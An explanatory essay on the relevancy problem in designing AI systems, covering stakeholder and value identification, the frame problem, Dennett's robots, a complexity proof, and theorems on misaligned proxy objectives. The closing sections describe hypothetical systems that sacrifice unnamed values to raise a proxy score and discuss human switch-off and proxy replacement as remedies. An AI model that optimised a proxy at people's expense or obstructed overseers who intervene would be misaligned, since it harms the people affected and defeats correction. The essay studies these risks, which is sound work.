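# The relevancy problem in designing AI systems: how designers identify the stakeholders, values and knowledge that matter

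## What the relevancy problem is

The relevancy problem is that designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to find out which people, values and facts about the world a system must take into account, but nobody can know all of these beforehand. The formulation comes from Kuilman's (2025) doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *AI that Glitters is not Gold*. Kuilman asks how a designer could know every relevant detail, so that a design includes all the necessary stakeholders, values and knowledge. He calls this "a highly improbable feat", except to those who believe that the universe is calculable and that we have infinite time.

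A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected without interacting with either. For example, a driver using a navigation app is a direct stakeholder, and the residents of a quiet street where the app sends traffic are indirect stakeholders. A *value* is something people consider important in life, especially morally, such as privacy or fairness. A fact, person or value is *relevant* if it bears on whether the system does what it ought to do in a given situation.

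Kuilman came to the problem through a debate about what it takes for people to keep meaningful control of machines, which began with autonomous weapons and spread to other systems. One requirement in that debate, the tracking condition, is that a system should respond to the relevant moral reasons in its situation. A moral reason is a consideration that counts towards how one ought to act. Kuilman sees a practical difficulty in that somebody has to know which reasons are relevant to build a system that tracks them.

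In *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) criticise work on *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. Theorists of alignment tell designers to keep track of the relevant moral reasons, embed the relevant values, or have the system learn from the relevant behaviour, but they seldom explain how to find any of these. Kuilman and colleagues grant that this omission is understandable, because a definition of relevance general enough to apply everywhere is likely to be too vague to guide any particular implementation.

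A more technical approach does not remove the need to decide what is relevant. If a team has the system infer values from what people do, instead of writing them down, someone on the team still picks the data and features and decides what counts. A team that uses workshops still has to pick the participants. Even a team that never raises the question makes the decision implicitly, by assuming that the data it already has are the right structure and scope.

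### The two halves of the difficulty

Kuilman and colleagues divide the difficulty into two parts. The first is formalisation. To put a situation into a computer, a designer has to turn it into data, features and something to optimise, and this leaves things out. Often she cannot measure what she cares about, so she has the system optimise a *proxy*, a measurable substitute. For example, the makers of a search engine who want it to find relevant documents may have it rank them by clicks. Older documents have had more time to gather clicks, so the ranking favours them. Kuilman and colleagues find that understandable for literature, where the classics have withstood the test of time, but doubtful for scientific information. The designer cannot tell from the click count alone which kind of document she is dealing with.

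Categories cause similar problems. A hospital may want software that discriminates between the sick and the healthy, in the sense of telling them apart. If the software recognises only the sick patients of one gender, it discriminates in the bad sense, unless the disease occurs only in that gender. The designer needs to know something about the disease to tell which has happened. Definitions can also become outdated. A platform's operators may define honesty as not recommending misinformation, and then a new falsehood appears that their definition doesn't cover, or scientists change their minds about an old one. Kuilman and colleagues connect this half of the problem to the frame problem, the old question in AI of how a reasoner picks out what matters without examining everything.

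The second half of the problem is that the designer's knowledge is limited. She can ask stakeholders about what she doesn't know, but their knowledge is limited too, they disagree with each other, and she has to choose whom to ask before hearing what they would tell her.

The two halves of the problem should be kept separate because a remedy for one does little for the other. A designer who could represent anything in her software would still leave out a group she had never heard of. Another might talk to everyone who uses a benefits office and learn that they care most about being treated with dignity at the counter, but find no variable that can represent it.

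### Context, goal and salience

Kuilman and colleagues break relevance into parts to specify what a designer can miss. *Context* is the situation and data that the design covers. The *goal*, which they call *telos*, is what the system optimises. *Salience* is about which patterns the system can pick up.

Kuilman and colleagues give children as an example of a group overlooked in the design of recommender systems, which pick the next video or song for a user. Developers design these systems mostly for adults, but children use them too. When the user is a child, Kuilman and colleagues write, a designer may have to consider education and development as well as what the child wants, and the parents are probably stakeholders too. Some years earlier, *Building Community* (Pera, Fails and colleagues, 2018), a report on a workshop about children and recommenders, had described a prolific research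 field that had done little to explore the limits of its methods for "non-traditional stakeholders, such as children".

Kuilman and colleagues leave the example there, without taking it through their three parts. Doing so turns up a different omission each time.

Designers can overlook the context in which people use a system. If they had adults in mind, their data describe adults, and they may have assumed that each account has one viewer, which is often false in a family. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations, includes an experiment on this situation. Automated browsers played an adult by watching ten videos, paused for five minutes, and then played a child by watching ten more, as if a caregiver had handed over the device. In 35 trials, the adult persona watched in Russian and the child persona in Kyrgyz. YouTube's recommendations draw on the videos a user has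 already watched, and browser cookies keep that record going even when nobody has logged in. Two people with different ages and languages can therefore leave a single history, and the system can detect that there are two of them only by inferring it from the change in viewing.

Even if the designers fix that, and the system knows when a child is watching, its goal can still be wrong. Developers traditionally build recommenders to maximise engagement, as *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes. With that goal, identifying the child only helps the system keep her watching. Engagement may be a passable proxy for whether an adult enjoys a film, but it is a much worse proxy for whether a six-year-old is learning anything.

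Salience is the hardest of the three to see. Suppose the designers have identified the right user and want to serve her development. Their system records what she clicks, how long she watches and what she skips. She may watch one video to the end because she likes counting along, and another because it frightens her and she can't look away. These can look the same in the log, so the system can't learn the difference. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* partly addresses one sort of harm by adding content warnings to ordinary preference data, so that researchers can measure, for instance, how often a recommender shows animal deaths to people who would rather avoid them. The choice of model also matters. Kuilman and colleagues point out that a model with a strong bias towards the general pattern adapts less to outliers, and children may be outliers if they account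 for a small share of viewing.

The parts overlap, so a missing label could count as a gap in the data (context) or as a pattern the system can't detect (salience). Kuilman and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in sexist automated hiring. They say it is unclear whether the developers optimised the wrong thing, had limited data or used a model with the wrong means of finding patterns, and all three may be true. A designer can therefore use the scheme to decide where to look, but can't always use it to determine which part has failed. The children's example also sits uneasily with the paper's assumption that systems are in their intended use, since a child using a recommender for adults is arguably outside that use. The example is still a strong one, because unintended users are among the easiest stakeholders to forget.

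### What is relevant, who thinks so, and who gets to say

Kuilman and colleagues remark that, in practice, relevance in value alignment comes down to what a group of stakeholders thinks is relevant during the design, rather than what actually is relevant. They then ask whether the designer has invited the relevant stakeholders. This involves three separate questions that people easily confuse.

Whether late-night videos reduce a seven-year-old's sleep does not depend on what anyone in a meeting believes. What parents consider relevant is a separate question, since they might worry about swearing and never mention sleep. A third question is who gets to decide what is relevant. If the company surveys only its paying subscribers, it will hear from adults, some of whom have no children.

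A team that confuses the first two questions holds a good workshop and treats whatever came up as the list of relevant values, though the list only records what the participants thought of. An expert can make the opposite mistake and be so sure of what is relevant that she sees no point in asking anybody. On the third question, the choice of whom to invite can settle much of the outcome, even though it looks like logistics. Whoever frames the problem also partly decides the answer. In Kuilman's transport example, planes look worth pursuing if speed is a major factor, but we might avoid them altogether if the climate is the relevant factor.

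For values, at least, the first question may be the same as the second, since privacy may be relevant only because people care about it, with no further fact to discover. But people can care about something and not think of it during a workshop, or change their minds once they understand what the system does with their data. They also disagree. If a parent wants a limit and the child wants the next video, designers can't write down a single answer to what the stakeholders think.

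### The Collingridge dilemma

If a designer skips this work and releases the system to learn from its use what she has missed, she faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

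*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of young technologies are hard to know early on because the technologies are still changing shape, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and work them into social and economic life. The same process makes technologies hard to change later. Getting rid of cars, to use Kuilman's example, would mean dealing with the vehicles, the roads, the signs, the driving instructors and examiners, and the habits of everyone who has arranged their life around driving.

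He thinks AI becomes entrenched faster than older technology, and cites ChatGPT, which changed the workplace in a year or months, whereas infrastructure takes decades to build. He offers no measurement for this. AI's effects may also be easier to correct, since fast adoption reveals them sooner and a company can update software more easily than a government can move a motorway. Everything around the software is slow to change, including staff who have forgotten the old procedure and other products that depend on the software.

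The dilemma makes the relevancy problem worse, because designers often learn that they have missed a stakeholder when the system is already in use. Kuilman treats entrenchment and relevancy as problems that compound each other. If a design fits some people badly, they face a further barrier when it has also become hard to change.

Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling's list of them includes keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment so that decisions can still be corrected. They complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with these remedies. Kuilman and colleagues favour contestability as a remedy, which means that affected people can dispute a system's outcomes or design and have it changed as a result.

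### Complete lists and good-enough lists

Kuilman and colleagues accept that no list of relevant people, values and facts can be complete, but they reject the claim that no such list can be good enough to build on. Incompleteness therefore does not prove that designers cannot succeed. In a footnote they allow that value alignment in its ideal form is improbable if not infeasible, but add that we can surely make better machines. In his dissertation Kuilman calls technological development a *wicked problem*, a term the planning theorists Rittel and Webber used for problems that have no clear definition and no complete solution. Some solutions to such problems are still better than others.

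The second claim does not follow from the first, because an omission does no damage if the system never encounters a situation where the missing item matters. Designers partly control which situations a system encounters. A recommender that runs only inside a company's library of staff training videos can ignore children without harming any. Kuilman and colleagues write that systems which are brittle in new circumstances can still be effective if people apply them correctly and "hem them in". How much a designer may leave out also depends on what is at stake. Some omissions that are tolerable in a system that makes playlists would be intolerable in one that decides on benefits.

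But a designer cannot tell from the list itself whether it is good enough, because she does not know what is missing. Good performance doesn't prove that the list is good enough either. Kuilman and colleagues note that developers train models to work on typical cases, so the difficult ones may not show up at first inspection. The makers of a recommender for adults, for example, could have tested it on thousands of adults with excellent results and learned nothing about the children.

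## Why no designer can list everything relevant in advance

The best-known argument that no list of relevant facts can be complete comes from work on robots. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in mathematical logic, so that a machine could work out the consequences of a plan before carrying it out. They had trouble stating what an action leaves unchanged, and they called this the *frame problem*. Philosophers later used the name for the broader question of how a reasoner picks out what matters. Logicians have largely solved the original problem, but philosophers still disagree about the broader one, which Kuilman and colleagues apply to designers.

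### Counting what stays the same

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates the narrow problem with two actions. Suppose a programmer writes one rule that painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and another that moving an object to a certain place puts it there. A robot takes a red object in the house, paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but only its location follows from the two rules, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

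The obvious repair is to add the missing statements, which logicians call *frame axioms*. One frame axiom would be that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting an object doesn't change its location. Two actions and two properties require few such statements, but the total grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of properties. With 100 actions and 500 facts that can change, there are 50,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes three facts, the programmer needs 300 statements about what changes and 49,700, more than 99 per cent of the total, about what does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this burden is unwelcome even if the statements belong only to the designer's specification and never enter a computer's memory.

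She can't replace them all with a single rule that nothing changes, because some things do. She wants a default by which the system assumes that a fact is unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic doesn't allow such defaults, because adding a statement never removes a conclusion. If the system has concluded that the object is still blue, adding the fact that it fell into a pot of red paint on the way can't cancel that conclusion. Researchers therefore put a lot of effort into logics in which new information can overturn old conclusions, and found it harder than they expected.

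### Reiter's solution, and what it takes for granted

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what he called "a simple solution (sometimes)" that stays within classical logic. The programmer no longer writes a statement for every pair. She writes one for every fact, a *successor-state axiom*, which covers everything that can make the fact true and everything that can make it false. Its general form is:

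*A fact holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false.*

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, gives the example of a murder. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea. She drinks it and dies of poisoning, and we know that the tea was harmless before he added the milk. Thielscher uses two axioms. Under the first, a substance is poisoned after an action if and only if the action mixed something poisoned into it or it was poisoned already. Under the second, a person is alive after an action if and only if she was alive before and the action was not her drinking something poisoned. Thielscher never has to state that the aunt survives the pouring of the milk, because that follows from the second axiom, since pouring milk isn't drinking poison. It also follows that the milk was poisoned, because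 nothing else could have poisoned the tea.

Because each axiom uses "if and only if", it lists every cause of a change to a fact, so if none of those causes occurs, the fact stays the same. With 100 actions and 500 facts, the programmer needs 500 axioms, which together cover the 300 effects. She no longer has to write the other 49,700 statements that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

The axiom still requires repeated computation. If a system needs a fact several actions later, Thielscher explains, it has to apply the axiom again at each step to carry the fact forward. His own calculus is meant to reduce this work. His stated condition that "a fixed, finite set of actions is considered relevant" matters more for designers. In his example, a poisoned substance stays poisoned for ever because he considers no action that would decontaminate it. This assumption suits his murder story, but a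 programmer who forgot about antidotes would get the same axiom, and her system would conclude with the same certainty that the substance stays poisoned.

The teaching slides *KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) list a related limitation of this kind of logic, which is that it covers only known actions and leaves out hidden actions from outside and unnamed events. If a butler slipped something into the cup while nobody was looking, the axioms would still lead to the milk. Reiter removed the work of writing down what stays the same once somebody has decided which facts and actions there are, but the relevancy problem is about making that decision.

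### Dennett's robots

The broad problem does not depend on any particular logic. Wheeler (2008) defines it in *Cognition in Context* as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in their context. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced it with a story about three robots in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that information but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

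Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. In the same situation, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as it is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. So the designers teach their next robot, R2D1, the difference between relevant and irrelevant implications. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

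R1 considered too little and R1D1 too much, which Kuilman and colleagues call undershooting and overshooting. R2D1 is the most instructive of the three, because its designers understood the dilemma and tried to escape it with a test for relevance. The test doesn't save any work, since R2D1 has to derive an implication and judge it before putting it on the list of things to ignore. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made the same point about logic in a passage that Dennett quotes. If you add axioms about relevance to a logical system, you still get all the unwanted theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

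What is relevant depends on the context, which creates a further regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. The robot therefore has to recognise the context first. But according to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, it can do this only by using features it has selected as relevant based on a broader context, which it would also have to recognise.

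A faster search would not help designers list everything relevant in advance. A search engine can already find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but it is unclear how anyone would work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the task.

McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved, and to find another name for the rest. Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, argued that Dennett's problem of ignoring obviously irrelevant knowledge only superficially resembles the frame problem in AI and is easily solved by slight variations on familiar AI techniques.

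R2D1 fails partly because Dennett has it ignore implications one at a time. People dismiss whole classes of facts at once. Someone can decide that the weather in Uganda has nothing to do with the wagon without considering each town. So the regress doesn't prove that nobody can ignore anything. But anyone who dismisses a whole class of facts is assuming, without checking, that none of them is relevant.

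In 1971, AI researchers had planning systems assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Dennett imagines relying on this assumption to get a midnight snack. He carries a plate with a turkey sandwich to the table, but in the system's model the turkey stays in the kitchen because nobody specified that it moves with the plate. A programmer can fix this by changing the definition of carrying or of plates, but only by creating new problems elsewhere.

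### Conditions that nobody thinks to state

The frame problem is about the effects of an action, while the *qualification problem*, another of McCarthy's terms, is about the conditions that have to hold for the action to work. McCarthy illustrates it with an old puzzle, in a passage Dennett quotes at length. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. Told that bridges are excluded, he proposes a helicopter. Told the solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

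You could answer each objection by adding a sentence to the puzzle, but you would never finish. People normally deal with this by assuming that other things are equal. As Dennett notes, that phrase is useful because we don't have to specify the other things, and if we could specify them all, we wouldn't need it.

Whenever designers specify how a system should behave, they assume, usually without noticing, that they can list everything relevant in advance. Kuilman and colleagues quote an example from Alan Turing that shows the difficulty. Suppose the rule is to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault makes both appear together. Stopping looks like the cautious choice, but Turing pointed out that it could cause trouble later. For instance, there might be an ambulance behind you. He concluded that it appears to be impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality,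 even for those arising from traffic lights.

This example is persuasive but isn't a proof, so Turing was right to write "appears". Kuilman and colleagues extend it to machine learning, where nobody writes the rules by hand. They argue that data and a model that suit one set of circumstances may not suit another, so a learned function can't be guaranteed to cover every case either. They are right that there is no guarantee, but unlike a rulebook, a learned function produces some output even for a combination nobody foresaw, such as red and green together. That output may be sensible, though the designer can't know this beforehand.

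### How hard it is to compute what is relevant

There are also too many combinations of factors to check each one. Suppose a team has listed 30 candidate factors and wants to know which of them its system needs. Each factor is either in or out, so there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, or about 1.07 billion. Considering one subset per second would take the team 34 years, and each additional factor would double the time.

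This number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team can ask whether each factor is relevant instead of going through the subsets. That makes only 30 questions, but each of them can be very hard.

*Relevancy in Problem Solving* (Kwisthout, 2012) shows why no designer can list every relevant factor in advance. In its proof, a factor is relevant if changing it can change the outcome, even if that happens in only one situation. With 30 yes-or-no factors, that situation could be any of about 537 million combinations of the other 29.

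Kwisthout proves that deciding whether a factor is relevant is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems where anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Here the evidence is two situations that differ only in that factor and have different outcomes. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

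The proof starts from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. The proof takes any such formula and attaches a new variable to it with the word "and". If no assignment makes the original formula true, the extended formula is always false, so the new variable is irrelevant. If some assignment does make it true, the new variable decides the outcome under that assignment, so it is relevant. A fast test for relevance would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability, so finding the smallest set of factors that preserves all the outcomes is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

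Kwisthout shows that the problem remains just as hard when every factor has only two values, such as old and young or close and far, and he doesn't prove that any other restriction makes it manageable. He leaves open whether there is a fast way to find a set that is almost the smallest, or one that is the smallest with high probability. He hopes that someone will find a formal way to separate the hard problems from the easy ones.

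Relevant factors are easy to identify when the outcome is a score that is a weighted sum of factors, because a factor is then relevant exactly when its weight isn't zero. The difficulty comes from factors that matter only in combination with others.

A designer can show that age is relevant by pointing to two patients who differ only in age and need different treatments. To show that age is irrelevant, the designer would have to prove that no such pair exists, and nobody knows a similarly short way to do that in general.

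Kwisthout's theorem applies when the full list of candidate factors is given, along with a formula for the right outcome. With such a formula, a computer could deal with 30 yes-or-no factors by brute force. A designer is worse off. She has no formula, because each case requires a judgement about what the system ought to do, and her list may lack the factor that matters. On the other hand, the NP-hardness result is about finding the smallest possible set in the worst case, and a design can usually tolerate a few superfluous factors. Unless most computer scientists are wrong about NP, no fast general procedure could do the job for designers, but that doesn't mean they will fail.

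### From the robot to the designer

Kuilman and colleagues extend Dennett's robot example to the people who design AI systems. That step needs checking, because designers are in a very different position from the robots. A robot in the example has no common sense and nobody to ask, and it must act before the bomb goes off. A designer already knows that things on a wagon move with the wagon, and she has months to work and colleagues who can point out what she has forgotten.

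The argument from time pressure mostly doesn't apply to designers. It is central for Dennett, who writes that a creature that could solve any problem given a million years would not be intelligent at all. But a design team that considers too many things will be late or over budget, which is much less serious than what happened to R1D1. Designers also stop considering things at some point rather than getting stuck in the regress, though they may not stop at the right point.

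The designer also differs from the robot in having common sense, but it can mislead her. Dennett points out that we don't notice utterly banal facts when we plan. For example, nobody making a snack thinks about the fact that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. AI researchers noticed such facts because their computers started out knowing nothing. A designer may likewise leave something out of a specification because she has never had to think about it.

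Expertise has a similar drawback. Kwisthout introduces *expected relevancy*, a person's own estimate, from 0 to 1, of how relevant a factor is. This estimate depends on experience. Experts can use it to cut a problem down to a manageable size, but they may also dismiss the factor that matters. He cites a graduate student in chemical engineering who tried to work out whether dominoes could cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. They can't, because every domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. The student worked for 18 hours and filled more than 60 pages of a notebook with mathematics without seeing that colour was relevant, which suggests that extra time doesn't help much if the person keeps representing the problem in the wrong way.

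Three parts of the argument do carry over. One is that unforeseen contexts arise. Common sense works best on the spot, where a person can see that the boat has no oars, but a designer has to use hers months in advance. Kuilman and colleagues observe that people update what they treat as relevant on the fly, while a system stays within the range its training gave it. They mention a navigation system that sent drivers through wildfires in California. Any of its designers would have known not to drive into a fire, but that knowledge could help the drivers only if someone had built it into the system.

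Early AI researchers tried to build in this sort of knowledge by giving systems stereotyped "scripts" for common situations. Dennett describes this as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems a system is likely to encounter. Such systems do well when events follow the script, but they typically can't recover gracefully when events depart from it. The designer then adds a provision for the case that went wrong, which amounts to a guess about what will happen in future.

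The fixed model also carries over. If a routing system has no input that reflects smoke, it can't take smoke into account, however obvious the smoke is to the driver. Reiter's axioms have the same limitation, since they cover only the actions that somebody listed. A current model that accepts images or free text partly avoids this limitation because nobody has to define a variable for smoke, but its designers still choose whether it gets a camera.

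The third part of the difficulty is that other people know things the designer doesn't. The story of the robots understates this part, because R1 had the information about the bomb and failed to use it. Dennett insists that even a robot with perfect knowledge of the probabilities could have the frame problem, because it would still have to find the relevant item among everything it knew. A designer, though, can search her own knowledge flawlessly and still miss a fact that only a nurse or a bus driver knows. Colleagues may not help much if they have the same training. Strictly speaking, this is ignorance rather than the frame problem, and the remedy is to ask people.

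McCarthy distinguished between redesigning a robot and telling it relevant facts, and noted that the person telling it facts doesn't need to understand much about how it works. Likewise, a bus driver who knows which bridge floods in spring can help the makers of routing software without understanding the software, but the makers have to think of asking bus drivers.

### Whether it is enough to cope

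One could object that people face the same problem every day and mostly cope, using rules of thumb and overlooking things. Theorists of bounded rationality, who study how to reason well with limited time and computing power, treat this as normal rather than as a failure of reason. Dennett agrees that people plan badly. When people move a piano, for example, a foreseeable obstacle can turn up halfway, even after a careful walk-through. He suggests that if we seldom paint ourselves into corners, it may be because we remember stories about fools who did, and because we check our progress often.

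The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that human limitations may justify drawing a boundary around what we consider, but they don't explain how we draw it in the right place. This is a strong objection to a theory of how the mind works. It has less force against a designer, because she doesn't have to explain her rules of thumb. She only needs them to catch what matters often enough. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between domains. Rules of thumb come from past cases, so they are least reliable in new ones. Checking your progress helps only if you can still turn back, which is easier with a piano on the stairs than with software that a whole organisation depends on.

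Kuilman and colleagues' doubts about value alignment concern an ideal system that would act appropriately in every edge case and novel circumstance. The frame problem and Turing's traffic lights are good reasons to give up on that ideal, but not on a particular system for a particular job. Kuilman and colleagues note that we benefit from institutions and policies even though these don't get everything right the first time either.

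In a small enough world, a designer can come close to a complete list. Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, moved about in an environment so simple that it could go through all its frame axioms. Its designers achieved this by removing nearly everything that might have been relevant. The designers of a hospital system can restrict what the software does, but they can't simplify the hospital in the same way.

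## What a missing value does to an aligned system

If no list of relevant values can be complete, a designer needs to know how much harm an omission can do. A system that optimises an objective can take resources from anything the objective leaves out, so one that captures nine of ten values can deliver far less than nine tenths of what people want.

Suppose a hospital has software that divides 12 hours of nursing time between giving medication, washing patients and helping them eat. The first hour spent on any of these does more good than the fifth, so let the true value of a schedule be the sum of the square roots of the hours. Spending four hours on each gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the software's objective counts only medication and washing, the software assigns six hours to each and none to meals, and the true value falls to 4.9.

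Giving a value an inaccurate weight does less harm than omitting it. If the objective includes meals at half their proper weight, the software still assigns them 80 minutes and the resulting value is 5.77, a loss of about 4 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when meals are left out.

The square root implies that going without help at meals does patients only limited harm. A logarithm better describes patients who can't feed themselves, because it falls without limit as the hours of help approach zero. With a logarithm, giving meals a tenth of their proper weight does serious harm, and leaving them out does unlimited harm.

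| How the objective treats meals | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Proper weight | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| Half the proper weight | 5.77 | 4.01 |
| A tenth of the proper weight | 5.13 | 2.93 |
| Left out | 4.90 | no lower limit |

With square roots, grossly underestimating a value is nearly as bad as omitting it. The harm from omitting it depends on how much people need what is missing, and the designer can't check that for a value she hasn't thought of.

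### The omitted-attribute theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the designer gives the system a proxy that includes fewer than L of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and because resources are limited, increasing one attribute beyond some point means reducing another. The system changes the world step by step, and its proxy score either reaches its maximum or rises without limit. The result doesn't depend on the system's algorithm, because the model doesn't specify one.

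If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This is what happened to the meals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state need not be bad, so their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is.

Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising the incomplete proxy is certain to bring people down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

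- The possible states that are at least that good form a *compact* set, which here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all those that meet the chosen level of utility. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the system can still lower an omitted attribute and raise a named one, as long as the floor leaves room. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state that meets the chosen level, so its utility must be below that level. A system that keeps optimising will eventually pass the first state's proxy score and stay above it, so its utility will stay below the chosen level.

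Both conditions matter. If the three uses of nursing time were perfect substitutes, only the total number of hours would count, and the schedule without meals would be as good as any other. Compactness fails in that case, because people lose nothing however far the system trades one attribute for another. The square-root example fails the other condition, because hours can't fall below zero and zero hours of help does a patient only limited harm. Omitting meals can even accompany an improvement. If the nurses had been spending all 12 hours on meals, for a value of 3.46, the software's schedule would raise the value to 4.9.

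Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include revenue and engagement in the proxy but leave out diversity and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, totaling 18. If the system lowers the two omitted attributes equally to raise the other two, the total first rises to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. A company that ran a short trial would see only the rise and conclude that its proxy worked.

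The loss in this example is limited, because the squares make it pointless to push diversity below zero. The example therefore shows how the problem arises, but not the unlimited loss in the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the system optimises its proxy fully, and many real systems stop well short of that.

### What the remedies require

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive is to forbid the system to change anything that the proxy leaves out. In a ward that currently gives two hours to medication, four to washing and six to meals, the allocation has a value of 5.86. If the proxy leaves out meals, the system keeps them at six hours and splits the other six equally between medication and washing, which raises the value to 5.91. Under this restriction, every gain on the proxy is a real gain, as long as the proxy values the attributes it includes as people do.

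The other remedy is to have a person replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a system could destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which gives up omitted attributes only as far as doing so improves the proxy. The person then names the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning those where a little more of the resource would currently do the most good. On the ward these are medication and washing. Moving time to them from meals helps for a while, but she has to change the proxy before the shift starts to do harm. The system must not change the world faster than she can react, and it must not obstruct her when she steps in.

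The two remedies together lead to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system leaves the others unchanged. On the ward, it would move time between meals and medication while keeping washing at four hours, so that all three get four hours and the value is 6.

These remedies reduce what the designer has to state at any one time, but somebody or something still has to track the rest. A system can hold meals constant only if it can detect changes in them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that making a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. A person who chooses attributes by their sensitivity has to know how much each one matters at the moment. The model describes people who know what they care about but can't put it all into the objective, whereas a designer with the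 relevancy problem may not know that some patients need help with eating. Regular review can still help her, because a nurse may notice that patients are losing weight, but the reviewers have to look at the patients as well as the proxy score.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They consider a highly capable system with a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions. They define catastrophe using two baselines. A humanoid robot that acts at random will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues set a threshold between these two outcomes and call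 any outcome below it catastrophic.

They prove that the designer has to supply at least this many bits of information:

*(1 ÷ the chance of attaining an outcome) × (roughly, the bits needed to identify one safe outcome)*

The chance in the first factor is the probability that a capable system could, if it tried, bring about the outcome most likely to be attainable. It matters because the designer doesn't know beforehand which outcomes will be attainable, so she has to supply fallbacks. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, she needs about a million fallbacks.

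For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the fallbacks might number in the millions or billions, which would make it hopeless to specify a safe objective. But the formula requires only enough information to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it fully, and that can be little if safe outcomes are fairly common. If the threshold is 0.5, the value from optimising an arbitrary objective is 0.001 (including an allowance for variation) and the chance of attaining an outcome is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. The bound reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, which Marklund and colleagues don't establish.

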